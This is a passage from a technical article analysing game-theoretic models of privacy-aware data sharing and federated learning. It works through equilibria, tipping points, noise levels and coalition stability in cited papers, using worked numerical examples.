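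The cut-offs also vary with the data. In a separate measurement on Netflix ratings, the two parties gained only 0.17 and 0.31 without protection. By the same calculation, if each party's partner were unconcerned about privacy, one party would leave at a ratio of about 0.19 and the other at about 0.39, compared with 1.150 on MovieLens.

This early experiment, published in 2019, used a very simple recommender. Its most useful result is probably the difference between withholding data and adding noise. That difference depends on the shape of the accuracy curve, and researchers could check it on a current model with more closely spaced noise levels.

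### When both parties care about privacy

Pejó and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the parties lose in the equilibria where both can add noise. They call this measure the *price of privacy*:

price of privacy = 1 − (total accuracy benefit in equilibrium)/(total accuracy benefit without protection).

The price of privacy is 0 if the parties share without protection and 1 if they train alone. Each entry below gives the equilibrium, followed by its price of privacy.

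| | Party 2: c/w up to 0.3 | Party 2: 0.4 to 0.9 | Party 2: 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1: c/w up to 0.3 | No noise; 0 | Party 2 at ε = 4; 0.066 | Both train alone; 1 |
| Party 1: 0.4 to 0.9 | Party 1 at ε = 4; 0.066 | Both at ε = 4; 0.131 | Both train alone; 1 |
| Party 1: 1 or more | Both train alone; 1 | Both train alone; 1 | Both train alone; 1 |

The last column conflicts with the earlier result. If party 1 has no privacy concerns, party 2 should keep sharing at ε = 4 until its ratio reaches 1.150, but here it stops at a ratio of 1.

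When one party adds noise, the total benefit falls by 6.6%. That party loses about 7% of its own benefit, so its partner must lose about 6%. This makes free-riding less tempting than in the precision game, where the other 99 people bear most of the harm from one person's noise.

The price of privacy measures only accuracy, so a high price doesn't necessarily mean that the parties have chosen badly. If both add noise, each keeps a benefit of about 0.860. With w = 1 and c = 0.9 for both, each gets a payoff of 0.14 with the noise and would get 0.09 without it. With c = 0.4, each gets 0.54 with the noise and would get 0.59 without it. They still add it because each party considers only its own loss of accuracy. Both parties add noise that leaves them worse off when c/w is between about 0.35 and 0.65.

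### Why the starting point matters

The table shows where the parties end up if they start from no protection and take turns choosing their best response. A general theorem about potential games guarantees that this process stops if each party has finitely many options, but it doesn't determine where. In the precision game, the process can stop at only one point. Here, full protection by both parties is always an equilibrium, so whenever sharing is also stable, the process can stop at two or more points.

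(The paper also states that, under a condition on the accuracy curves, there is always an equilibrium with some sharing. Its proof shows only that some equilibrium exists, and full protection already is one. At high enough privacy weights it is the only one.)

The equilibrium the parties reach depends on the noise they start with, because the more noise one party adds, the less the other can gain by staying. In the Netflix measurement, if one party started at ε = 0.67, the joint model was worse than the second party's own model, whatever level of protection the second party chose. The second party's best response was to withdraw, even if it gave privacy very little weight, and the first then had nothing to gain by staying. But with c/w at 0.1 for both parties, sharing at ε = 4 was also an equilibrium.

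In Yi and colleagues' game, the starting point can also determine which parties are left out. With 25 parties and a stable group size of 15, any of 11 groups of neighbours can form, and no member would want to leave.

Increasing w may therefore not restart a collaboration that ended when w fell. Once two hospitals that can train alone have both withdrawn, they are back in the deadlock at full protection, and no increase in w can break it.

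Hospitals that cannot train without the pool are in a better position. In the earlier example of ten hospitals with c = 0.004, it was an equilibrium for nobody to contribute at w = 1. Once w passes about 1.26, a hospital gains by contributing even if the other nine give nothing, so that equilibrium disappears.

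## What changes when more participants join?

As a group grows, each contributor gives less, because one contribution improves the model less when there are already many others. But taking part becomes more attractive, because contributors can share the loss of privacy needed for a useful model and each benefits from more data. The calculations below treat these two effects separately, starting with how much people give.

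### Each contributor gives less

In the precision game, each person's equilibrium precision is proportional to N^(−2/(s+1)). With s = 2 and c = w = σ² = 1, the outcome changes with N as follows.

| N | Precision per person | Total precision | Variance of the estimate | Variance if nobody added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
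| 1,000 | 0.008 | 7.9 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

A thousand people together provide only ten times as much precision as one person alone. Their estimate has 126 times the variance it would have with exact readings, compared with about six times for ten people.

Total precision grows slowly because existing members reduce their own precision whenever somebody joins. When an eleventh person joins a group of ten, the newcomer reports with a precision of 0.160, and each existing member drops from 0.171 to 0.160. Together the ten withdraw 0.105, about two-thirds of what the newcomer adds. In a large group, the share they withdraw is roughly 2/(s + 1), which is half for s = 3 and everything for s = 1.

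Chessa and colleagues prove that when participants are identical, the analyst is never worse off for admitting more of them. Under their assumptions about costs, each person's precision falls towards zero as N grows, but so does the variance of the estimate. Participants benefit too. In the example, the total loss per person falls from 1.89 for one person alone to 0.61 in a group of ten and 0.13 in a group of a thousand.

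If members care little about privacy, they start cutting back only once the group is larger. In the earlier example with c = 0.01, they start when an eighth person joins, and by then the variance has fallen to 1/7. Halving it to 1/14 takes a group of 55, although 14 people would be enough if they all kept reporting true readings.

People also give less if small errors hardly bother them. Roussillon and colleagues cover the case where the harm grows with the square of the variance. With s = 2, each person's precision then falls as N^(−3/4) instead of N^(−2/3), so a group a thousand times as large supplies 5.6 times as much precision in total, rather than ten times.

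With a linear privacy cost, total precision doesn't grow. A newcomer with the same cost as the others only replaces precision that they would have supplied. The same happens with records on Karimireddy and colleagues' learning curve, where ten identical hospitals together contribute 1,000 records, as many as the single hospital in the earlier example.

The total does grow if the privacy cost rises faster than the number of records. Suppose it rises with the square of that number, and 1,000 records still cost 0.1. The total is then proportional to N^(2/5):

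| Hospitals | Records per hospital | Total records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 760 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 190 | 1,900 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 | 0.86 |

So whether a growing group collects more data depends on how privacy loss rises with the number of records. The membership inference experiments described earlier give little reason to expect more data, since they suggest that the total loss may rise more slowly than the number of records.

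### Sharing the privacy cost of a model

New participants reduce what everyone else has to reveal, even when the total amount of data stays the same. If ten identical hospitals contribute equal shares of the 1,000 records, each one's privacy cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and its payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.74. Sharing the records this way can also make a model possible when no hospital would accept the full privacy cost alone.

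To see how far this goes, suppose N identical hospitals contribute equal numbers of records in the pool-only setting. As in the earlier ten-hospital example, the total equals a lone hospital's best positive contribution, M* = k^(1/3) · (w/c)^(2/3). Each hospital bears only 1/N of the privacy cost, so its payoff is

u = w · [a − (2 + 1/N) · (kc/w)^(1/3)].

As long as the model has some accuracy, each further record from one hospital adds less than the one before. No other contribution in that range is therefore better than its equal share. The remaining option is to give nothing and let the model become useless, for a payoff of zero. An equilibrium with equal positive contributions therefore exists exactly when u is at least zero:

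c/w ≤ a³ / (k · (2 + 1/N)³).

Karimireddy and colleagues do not state this boundary, but it follows from their accuracy curve and linear cost. For N = 1 it is a³/(27k), the cut-off for a lone hospital. With a = 0.95 and k = 10, it takes these values:

| N | Highest c/w | Total records at that c/w | Accuracy at that c/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0032 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.0093 | 49 | 0.05 |
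| Very large | 0.0107 | 44 | 0 |

The second hospital makes the most difference, raising the highest workable c/w ratio by 73%. Expanding beyond ten hospitals adds at most another 16%. No group of any size can sustain contributions at a ratio above 27/8 (about 3.4) times the lone hospital's limit.

The last two columns show that this gain is worth less than it seems. The size of the pool depends on c/w, not N, so two hospitals reach the same accuracy as ten at a given c/w. Ten hospitals can sustain contributions at a ratio of 0.0093, but the resulting model is almost useless. At a ratio of 0.004, where a lone hospital contributes nothing, either group would reach an accuracy of 0.27, which is low but perhaps worth having.

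A larger group also doesn't remove the deadlock, because above the lone hospital's cut-off of 0.0032, universal refusal remains an equilibrium for any N. The boundary also assumes exactly equal costs. If costs differ even slightly and records are plentiful, the hospital with the lowest cost again decides alone, and the first row of the table applies. I would therefore read the other rows as upper limits on what sharing the cost could achieve, not as forecasts.

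### When a protocol can benefit everyone

For parties that can train alone, Tsoy and colleagues ask when a server can set noise levels that leave every party better off. If the parties are identical and estimate an average, the condition given earlier amounts to

N > 1 + κ²ρ²/w.

Here ρ is the precision of a party's own average, which is n/σ² if it has n records with variance σ². The number κ links noise to privacy. A party that adds noise with standard deviation α has a differential privacy guarantee of ε = κ/α, apart from a small probability that the guarantee fails, and

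κ = B · √(2 ln(1.25n²)) / n,

where B is the width of the range in which records can lie. One record can move an average of n records by at most B/n, so parties with more records need less noise. But ρ also appears in the condition, and a party whose own estimate is already precise has less to gain from the others.

In the paper's simulations, n = 100, σ = 10 and B = 20, so ρ = 1, κ ≈ 0.87 and κ²ρ² ≈ 0.755. The value σ = 10 is the largest possible when B = 20, and it requires every record to lie exactly 10 above or 10 below the mean. A deal needs at least two parties when w = 1, nine when w = 0.1 and 77 when w = 0.01.

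The paper also gives the common noise level that maximises the parties' payoff. For w = 0.1, it leads to the following results.

| N | Variance of the noise | Squared error | Privacy loss | Gain over estimating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 304 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 33 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 38 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

A party that estimates alone has a squared error of 1. A perfect estimate with no loss of privacy would be worth 0.1, so a thousand parties get 83% of the largest possible gain.

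As more parties join, the best noise level first falls and then rises. With nine parties there is almost nothing to gain, so the protocol adds enough noise to hide nearly everything. As the group grows, each message benefits more recipients, so clearer messages become worthwhile. Beyond about 33 parties, there are enough messages that each can be noisier while the combined estimate still improves. In a very large group, the precision that a party receives grows roughly with √N. Privacy loss in this model is close to linear in precision when the noise is heavy. If it were exactly linear in the precision game, self-interested people would not increase their total precision at all as more joined.

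If parties have different accuracy weights, a newcomer never makes a deal harder to find. A deal requires the fractions ζ_i defined earlier to add up to more than one, and each newcomer adds a positive fraction. If no weight falls below some fixed minimum, the sum eventually passes one as more parties join.

Tsoy and colleagues extend this to a much wider class of payoffs with a two-step argument. The server first chooses enough noise to make each party's privacy loss so small that a perfect model would more than make up for it. It then admits parties until their combined data overcomes enough of the noise to make the model worth that loss. The proof assumes that no party can train a nearly perfect model alone, that there are only finitely many kinds of payoff, and that enough noise makes the privacy loss negligible no matter how many others take part.

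"Enough parties" may be a very large number for a model with many parameters. For joint training by gradient steps, the condition for identical parties becomes

(N − 1)²/N ≥ 4Lμd · κ²ρ²/w,

where d is the number of parameters and L and μ describe how sharply the training loss curves. In this version, κ and ρ refer to gradients instead of averages. Each party adds noise to every parameter, so the number of parties needed grows roughly in proportion to d if nothing else changes. Suppose Lμκ²ρ²/w is 0.01. A model with 100 parameters then needs 6 parties, and one with 10,000 needs 402. In practice other things do change, since larger models also have different gradients. The formula also relies on an upper bound on the error, for a class of loss functions much simpler than those of neural networks. Still, it is a reason not to apply the small numbers from the averaging example to a diagnostic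 model.

### Accepting a noise level and choosing one

These results look far more favourable than the earlier finding that nobody would share voluntarily in the averaging game of Tsoy and colleagues. The payoffs are the same, but in the theorem the server sets the noise, and parties accept or reject the protocol rather than choosing their own noise. The protocol counts as beneficial if everyone does better under it than by estimating alone.

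With a hundred parties in the example, a party that sent nothing but still received the others' messages would raise its gain from 0.052 to 0.072. This extra gain of 0.020 shrinks as the group grows, to 0.008 with a thousand parties, but never disappears. In a related game about coalitions, Bassily and colleagues find that letting many players choose their own noise levels is highly inefficient, while a centrally set level comes within a constant factor of the best joint outcome.

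Even when the server controls the noise, a party's decision to accept depends on how many others it expects to accept. Suppose the server sets the variance at 38, the best level for a hundred parties, and gives the messages only to those who accept. Each party that accepts loses 0.020 in privacy, however many others do. The better estimate is worth about 0.019 to it with nine others and about 0.020 with ten, just enough to outweigh the loss. So all hundred parties accept if they expect at least ten others to, and none accepts if they expect fewer.

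*Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* calls such a threshold a *tipping point*. In that model, clients use a shared forecast of how much data the coalition will have to decide whether to join, and the actual amount becomes their next forecast. If the forecast starts just below a tipping point, the coalition shrinks round after round. If it starts just above, the coalition grows until it reaches a *stable equilibrium*, a size to which it returns after a small disturbance. The hundred identical parties complete either change in one round, whereas parties with different costs could join gradually, as each new member makes joining worthwhile for another.

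A server can lower the tipping point by setting a higher noise level, because this reduces the privacy loss proportionally more than the benefit. In the example, though, a party needs at least eight others however high the noise level is, which agrees with the theorem's minimum of nine parties.

### Populations too large to follow individually

A hospital might be able to predict what nine others will do, but someone with a phone can't do this for a million other users. *Mean-field games* avoid this problem by modeling each participant as responding to the population as a whole, on which no single participant has a noticeable effect. *Federated Learning as a Mean-Field Game* (Mehrjou, 2021) treats the local learners as players who affect one another only through the mean field, which is the server's combination of their gradients.

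Zhao and Chen also let each client choose its level of privacy by picking a noise strength from a short list (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the experiments). The paper writes the noise strength as ε, but here a larger ε means more noise, the reverse of the usual convention. Each client wants to minimise its training loss plus a privacy weight times δ. In this version of differential privacy, δ is a small allowance for cases in which the usual guarantee fails. At δ = 1, every procedure satisfies the guarantee, so it provides no protection.

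The procedure for finding an equilibrium starts with a guess for the average noise strength, computes each client's best response to it, and uses the average of those responses as the next guess. It stops when the average no longer changes. The work per client doesn't grow with the number of clients, whereas in the ordinary game each client has to respond to every other client's choice. The paper proves that such a steady average exists if clients who are indifferent between two settings can be split between them.

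To keep the privacy loss from adding up over the rounds, the paper's method moves the data points at random while pulling them towards a fixed bell curve. If the noise is strong enough, the influence of one client's data fades with every round, and the bound on δ shrinks exponentially. (The bound also falls as N grows, an example of privacy gained from the crowd.)

The experiments do not meet the conditions for that result. With the paper's settings and the largest gradients it allows, the noise strength must exceed 1.01, but clients choose 0.3 or 0.5 in the reported equilibrium. The authors say that their settings lie at the edge of the condition and that the simpler tasks rely on a weaker bound.

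The experiments also use only 5, 8 and 10 clients. The 8-client test used a synthetic two-class task, and the 10-client test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The comparison includes DP-SGD, the usual method of adding noise to gradients, and a version of the new method in which all clients use the same noise strength.

| Method | Two-class accuracy | Two-class guarantee | MNIST accuracy | MNIST guarantee |
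|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 50.0% | ε = 14.2, δ = 0.00001 | 12.0% | ε = 23.7, δ = 0.00001 |
| Same noise for all | 46.0% | ε = 1, δ = 0.10 | 12.6% | ε = 1, δ = 0.15 |
| Mean-field game | 46.0% | ε = 1, δ = 0.47 | 9.4% | ε = 1, δ = 1.0 |

No method clearly beats guessing on either task. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on ten digits and about half the time on two classes of equal size. On MNIST, the mean-field game has the lowest accuracy and an empty guarantee. Zhao and Chen fairly describe MNIST as a stress test in which the noise drowns out the gradients. Every figure comes from a single random seed, so even the order of the methods could be due to chance.

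The theory also has problems. According to the text, clients who care more about privacy choose weaker noise, but under the formula in the appendix they choose stronger noise, which makes more sense. The rule that clients use in the algorithm, as printed, involves no trade-off, because the training-loss and privacy terms both shrink as the noise gets stronger. Every client would therefore choose the strongest noise on the list, whatever its privacy weight and whatever the others did.

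A mean-field approximation can also mislead about how much people contribute to a shared estimate. In the precision game with a thousand people, each reports with a precision of 0.008. If everyone assumed that their own report had no effect on the total, they would all report nothing. The approximation would be off by only 0.008 per person, but those errors would add up to the estimate's entire precision of 7.9. Zhao and Chen avoid this problem because a client's noise also affects the training loss on its own data, so the client has a private reason to limit the noise even when the effect on everyone else is negligible.

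## What if a contributor's privacy depends on how many others take part?

In most of the games so far, what a contributor revealed depended only on their own choice. Someone who added noise to a reading before sending it had the same protection whether ten other people took part or ten thousand. But if an analyst collects exact values and adds noise only to the result, each person's value is hidden among everyone else's, so each person has more privacy when more people take part.

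### Hiding in an average

Suppose n people each have a value between 0 and 1, and an analyst publishes the average. Changing one person's value moves the average by at most 1/n. Before publishing, the analyst adds Laplace noise of scale b, which shifts the result by b on average. (This b has nothing to do with the benefit b_i in the payoff formula.) By the standard rule for this noise, each participant has a differential privacy guarantee of

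ε = 1/(n·b).

With b = 0.01, each participant gets ε = 1 if a hundred take part and ε = 0.1 if a thousand do. Someone who took part alone would get ε = 100, which is practically no protection. A newcomer therefore makes the others more willing to take part, whereas in the precision game a newcomer leads them to give less.

The noise protects people only from those who see the published result, since the analyst still sees every exact value. The same arithmetic applies to shared training if a server limits the size of each update, averages the updates and adds a fixed amount of noise. This method suits thousands of phones better than a few hospitals, because at b = 0.01 ten hospitals would each get ε = 10, which is weak protection.

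### A game about joining

*Privacy and Coordination* (Ghosh and Ligett, 2013) models this as a game. The analyst announces the amount of noise, and N people then decide whether to join. Each person has a tolerance r, the largest ε they accept. They know their own tolerance and the distribution of tolerances in the population, but not anyone else's tolerance. A person joins if the ε they expect is at most r.

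A participant has such a tolerance if the result is worth w to them and the harm from privacy loss is c·ε, because joining is then worthwhile when ε is at most w/c. This assumes that only participants benefit, as when an app gives personal advice only to people who share their data. If outsiders could use the result too, people would weigh the privacy loss only against the small improvement from their own record, and they would tolerate much less.

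Everyone who joins gets the same ε, so if one person is willing to join, so is everyone with a higher tolerance. In equilibrium there is therefore a threshold r*, and people join if their tolerance is at least r*. Someone exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, which gives the condition

[1/(N·b)] · [1 − F(r*)^N] / [1 − F(r*)] = r*,

where F(r*) is the share of people with a tolerance below r*. The left side is the ε that a participant expects. In a large group it is close to 1/b divided by the expected number of participants.

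The possible equilibria depend on whether anyone would join alone and accept ε = 1/b. If at least one person would tolerate an ε above 1/b, Ghosh and Ligett prove there is at least one equilibrium with participation, and exactly one if the population is large enough. If everyone's tolerance is below 1/b, nobody joining is an equilibrium. There are then either no equilibria with participation or at least two, except at a borderline noise level.

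If nobody tolerates an ε above 1, b must exceed 1 to rule out the deadlock, meaning noise as large as the whole range of the data. So with noise low enough to be useful, everyone may still refuse to take part, however large the population. But for any fixed noise level, a large enough population also has an equilibrium in which some people participate. In the best equilibrium, the one with the most participants, the share of people who join approaches 100% as N grows.

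### How a pool can tip

The following illustration simplifies the game by ignoring chance variation in people's tolerances. Suppose N = 1,000, b = 0.01, and tolerances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share q of the population joins, each participant gets ε = 0.1/q. The share of people who tolerate that is 1 − 0.1/q, so participation is self-consistent when

q = 1 − 0.1/q.

The solutions are about 11% and 89%, or 113 and 887 people. Zero participation is also self-consistent, because nobody would accept ε = 100. The full formula gives the same numbers.

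To see which of these outcomes would last, suppose people can sign up or withdraw in rounds until a closing date. After each round, the analyst posts how many people are signed up, and everyone uses the latest count to decide whether to take part.

| Round | Sign-ups, starting at 110 | ε | Sign-ups, starting at 120 | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110 | 0.91 | 120 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 91 | 1.10 | 167 | 0.60 |
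| 2 | 0 | – | 400 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 750 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 867 | 0.12 |
| Eventually | 0 | – | 887 | 0.11 |

The equilibrium at 113 is unstable. If three of the 113 leave, the remaining 110 have too little protection, and two rounds later the pool is empty. A few extra sign-ups would instead grow the pool to 887 people. At that size, it is safe unless more than 770 people leave at once.

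For other values of N and b, the self-consistent shares are

q = ½ · [1 ± √(1 − 4/(N·b))].

When N·b is below 4, the expression under the root is negative and zero is the only remaining solution. With b = 0.01, this happens in any population of fewer than 400.

Just above that limit, even the higher equilibrium is fragile. In a population of 405, participation is self-consistent at 180 and 225 people. Suppose 225 have signed up, and then ten of the 405, spread evenly over the range of tolerances, leave permanently. About 219 sign-ups remain in a population of 395. The pool then loses about three people per round for ten rounds, which might not cause alarm. After that the losses accelerate, and by round 20 nobody is left.

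Caring more about accuracy encourages participation in this game. Tolerance is w/c, so if everyone's w doubles, tolerances range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. This has the same effect on participation as doubling the analyst's noise.

### How much noise to announce

In the population of 1,000, the noise level changes both equilibria:

| Noise scale b | Stable participation | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
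| 0.02 | 947 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 887 | 113 |
| 0.005 | 724 | 276 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.003 | 0 | – |

Ghosh and Ligett point out that adding noise can reduce participation at some equilibria, and that these are the unstable ones. In the table, doubling b from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the unstable equilibrium from 113 to 53, so fewer people have to sign up before the pool grows by itself.

Reducing the noise is riskier. Suppose people's values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to their tolerances, and the analyst wants the average for all 1,000. Adding noise makes the published average less exact, but more people then take part. The expected squared error is smallest at b ≈ 0.0048, only a fifth above the level at which the pool collapses. An analyst who doesn't know the tolerances exactly would be wise to add more noise than that.

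Participants join based on the ε they expect, but turnout varies by chance, so they may get less privacy than they require. In Ghosh and Ligett's example with evenly spread tolerances and b = 5, an extreme amount of noise for values between 0 and 1, the least tolerant participant has about a 1.75% chance of this. With b = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the chance is about one half, although ε typically exceeds the person's tolerance by only about 1%. If the analyst posted a running count, people could wait until enough others had joined, but nobody would join first if everyone required an ε below 1/b.

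Much of this difficulty comes from fixing the noise in advance. Analysts who use differential privacy often fix ε instead and choose the noise to match the turnout. If the analyst promised ε = 0.113, the deadlock would disappear, because the same 887 people would join regardless of what they expected others to do, and the required noise would again be b = 0.01. Ghosh and Ligett considered this approach but rejected it, partly because an analyst may refuse to add as much noise as a low turnout would require. They also think people can judge a specific computation more easily than a value of ε. These reasons suggest that analysts will fix the noise in practice, but they don't make it a good choice.

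### When buyers spread their purchases

Having more participants can also protect each person's privacy without any added noise. *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (Sen, Wang and Ziani, 2024) studies a platform that sells its users' records to buyers with limited budgets. A user's privacy cost is a personal value v multiplied by the number of buyers who get that user's record. If there is one buyer, who can afford 200 randomly chosen records, each user's record has a one-half chance of being sold when there are 400 users and a one-quarter chance when there are 800.

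How participation responds depends on what users gain from joining. If the benefit is fixed, users with a small enough v always join, because even a lone user's privacy cost cannot exceed v times the number of buyers, so there is no deadlock. With v spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is a single level of participation at every price but one. That level never falls as the price of a record rises, since buyers can then afford fewer records. If the privacy cost did not depend on sales, the price would not affect who joins.

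If the benefit grows with the number of users, as on a social network, tipping points return. Suppose there are 1,000 potential users with v spread evenly, the buyer can afford 200 records, and joining is worth n/2,000 when n people join. When 0, 400 or 1,000 people have joined, no one wants to change their decision. With 500 users, more want to join, and with 300, some want to leave. If the price per record doubles, the buyer can afford only 100 records and the tipping point falls from 400 to 200.

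Sen and colleagues also find that the level of partial participation falls as the price rises, and they attribute this to a feedback loop in which a higher price drives users away. In this example, though, the middle level is a tipping point, so a higher price lowers it and makes full participation easier to reach.

The experiments also replaced the evenly spread values with a distribution based on a survey in which 10.7% of people reported low privacy concerns, 35.5% medium and 53.7% high. (The experiments seem to swap the medium and high shares.) In some of these simulations, several levels of participation were possible even with a fixed benefit. A single outcome in the simple case is therefore weak evidence that a real platform would have only one.

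### When other people's data reveal facts about you

In the cases so far, people have had more privacy when more others took part, but other people's data can also expose someone who stays out. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) cites a study by MIT students which found that the sexual orientation of a man's Facebook friends could predict his own, so friends who disclosed their orientation on the site could expose a man who had not disclosed his.

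*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how this dependence affects the decision to share. In its simplest example, a platform offers to buy data from two users. Each user has a trait with variance 1 and data that measure it with an independent error, also of variance 1. The two traits have correlation ρ. A user's privacy loss is v times the reduction in the platform's expected squared error in estimating that user's trait.

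With ρ = 0.9, a user who shares alone reduces the error about their own trait by 0.5 and about the other user's by ρ²/2, or 0.405. If the other user then shares too, the reduction for that user rises to 0.627. Sharing therefore adds only 0.222 to the second user's privacy loss, compared with 0.5 if the first user had refused. If v = 1 and the platform pays 0.3 for each user's data, a user gets the following payoffs.

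| | The other shares | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The user shares | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| The user refuses | −0.41 | 0 |

The game has two equilibria, one in which both refuse and one in which both share. They would be better off if both refused, but once one shares, refusing gives the other too little protection to justify giving up 0.3. The two-hospital game had the opposite problem, with each party holding back although both would have gained by contributing.

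Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed traits with independent errors, the extra information a person reveals by sharing their own data never increases as more of the others share. The payment needed to persuade someone to share therefore falls or stays the same as others join. In the example, the platform can profitably buy both users' data even if each values privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. The low price makes the users appear to care little about privacy. The outcome can be inefficient in this way only if people who value privacy highly have data correlated with someone else's.

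Better information would not solve the problem. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a monopolist collects too much data even though consumers understand exactly what they consent to. Requiring explicit consent may not be enough either if the firm can offer a discount to those who agree.

The same effect can lead hospitals to join shared training that leaves them worse off. In the earlier example, each of two hospitals got 0.75 by training alone and only 0.709 by joining, after a privacy loss of 0.1. Now suppose that each hospital's contribution reveals half as much about the other's patients as the other's own records would, and that the total loss is still 0.1 if both contribute. If its partner contributes, a hospital gets 0.70 by staying out and 0.709 by joining, so it joins. Both contributing is now an equilibrium, although each hospital would get 0.75 if neither contributed. More data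 in the pool therefore doesn't always mean that the contributors are better off.

### When refusing still protects

How much privacy a person keeps by refusing to contribute depends on what their data have in common with other people's. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a company that buys consumers' data and sells it to a firm that sets prices. The company has to pay each consumer only for the harm that their own record adds. If it removes identities and the errors in the data are independent, this payment falls to zero as the number of consumers grows. If it keeps identities, the payment doesn't fall to zero, because nobody else's record reveals the part of a person's tastes that is unique to them. Similarly, a patient with a very unusual condition may still have good reason to refuse when thousands of others have contributed.

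Other people's data can even make a contributor lose more privacy. In another of their cases, people's traits are unrelated but their measurements share an error, as they might if everyone used the same badly calibrated device. The other readings alone reveal nothing about a person who refuses to contribute. But if that person contributes, the analyst can use the other readings to estimate the shared error and subtract it. If the error has the same variance as the trait, one reading alone explains half of the variation in the trait, and with enough others it explains nearly all of it. Contributing then reveals about twice as much as it would if nobody else took part.

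Such inferences don't always harm the person they are about. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, describes an insurer that charges a customer 3 if it estimates the probability that they are willing to pay that much at more than one-third, and 1 otherwise. Someone else's record can triple the price for a customer who disclosed nothing by raising the estimate from 0.30 to 0.35, or reduce it from 3 to 1 by lowering the estimate from 0.35 to 0.30.

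*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting inferences, for instance by forbidding certain uses of data, removing revealing fields or applying differential privacy. But differential privacy limits only how much one person's record can change the result, not what can be inferred about that person from everyone else's records. If a thousand neighbours' records show that the local water causes an illness, a resident who stayed out of the study is as exposed as one who took part. Adding enough noise to hide the link would protect both residents, but it would also defeat the purpose of the study.

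## What happens when participants differ?

When everyone gets the result, participants who care a lot about privacy can free-ride on the one who cares least. If a group shares its result only with members, they must either join, perhaps adding a lot of noise, or go without the result. Bassily and colleagues study this choice for people who value privacy differently.

### Joining and adding noise

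Each of N people has one value, with variance σ², and wants to know the population average. Those who stay out use their own value as the estimate, so their expected squared error is σ². Those who join add Laplace noise to their value, and the group averages its k noisy reports with equal weight. Member i's loss is

loss_i = σ²/k + (2/k²) · (1/ε_1² + … + 1/ε_k²) + c_i · k^α · ε_i.

The first two terms are the error of the shared estimate, and the last is the privacy cost. The exponent α sets how this cost changes with the group size k. At α = 0, the cost depends only on a person's own noise. At α = −1, it is inversely proportional to k, because others see only the combined result. At α = 1, it is proportional to k, because every other member might misuse what they learn.

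A member who minimises this loss chooses

ε_i = (4/(c_i · k^(2+α)))^(1/3).

Someone who weights privacy loss eight times as heavily therefore chooses half the ε and adds noise with four times the variance. A planner who minimised the sum of all losses would make each ε k^(1/3) times as large as the members choose themselves, because one member's noise makes the estimate worse for all k members.

A coalition is *Nash-stable* if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming everyone else's noise stays the same. But members add more noise as the group grows, so a newcomer might regret joining. The paper therefore also defines a *robust-stable* coalition, which an outsider can enter only if nobody, including the newcomer, would want to leave after everyone has adjusted their noise. Every Nash-stable coalition is also robust-stable.

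A person can stay out of a coalition even when someone with a higher privacy cost joins. In one of the paper's examples, six people have costs of 0.0018, 0.00215, 0.0022, 0.015, 0.0155 and 0.017, with σ² = 0.25 and α = 1. The first four form a stable coalition, but so do the first three and the fifth. In that second coalition, the fourth person stays out, despite having a lower cost than the fifth, because joining would raise their loss from 0.25 to 0.251. If each person's cost is at least double the next lowest, a Nash-stable coalition can't leave out someone whose cost is lower than a member's.

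### Who should choose the noise?

Another example in the paper has five people, four with c = 0.1 and one with c = 0.4. It sets α = 0 and σ² = 1, so anyone who stays out has a loss of 1. The table extends the example to compare four ways of setting the noise if all five take part.

| | ε for the four | ε for the fifth | Error | Loss for each of the four | Loss for the fifth | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
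| Each person chooses | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 3.67 |
| Best single ε | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 3.05 |
| Slightly lower single ε | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.996 | 3.06 |
| Planner sets a level for each | 2.00 | 1.26 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 2.96 |

(Values between 0 and 1, which the noise formula assumes, can't have a variance above 0.25. With that variance, the comparison is the same if every c is an eighth as large and every ε is twice as large.)

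If everyone has to use the best single ε, the fifth person would leave. Reducing it to 1.60 keeps everyone in and leaves the group almost as well off, although the fifth person then gains very little. If each person is assigned a separate ε, all five are better off than if they chose their own.

Self-chosen noise does much more damage in large groups. Suppose a thousand people all have c = 0.1, with α and σ² as before. Each member's loss would be lowest, at 0.54, in a group of 12. But outsiders still gain by joining, and each newcomer leads the others to add more noise. The only robust-stable coalition has 190 members, each with a loss of 0.999, so they gain almost nothing from taking part. If an organiser instead set ε = 0.34 for everyone, all thousand could join with a loss of about 0.05 each.

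Bassily and colleagues prove that this pattern also holds when people's costs differ within fixed limits. As N grows, the error of the best stable estimate changes as follows.

| Privacy cost | A planner decides everything | People choose whether to join, with one ε for all | People choose whether to join and their own ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/k (α = −1) | N^(−1) | N^(−1) | N^(−1/3) |
| Does not depend on k (α = 0) | N^(−1/3) | N^(−1/3) | Does not fall |
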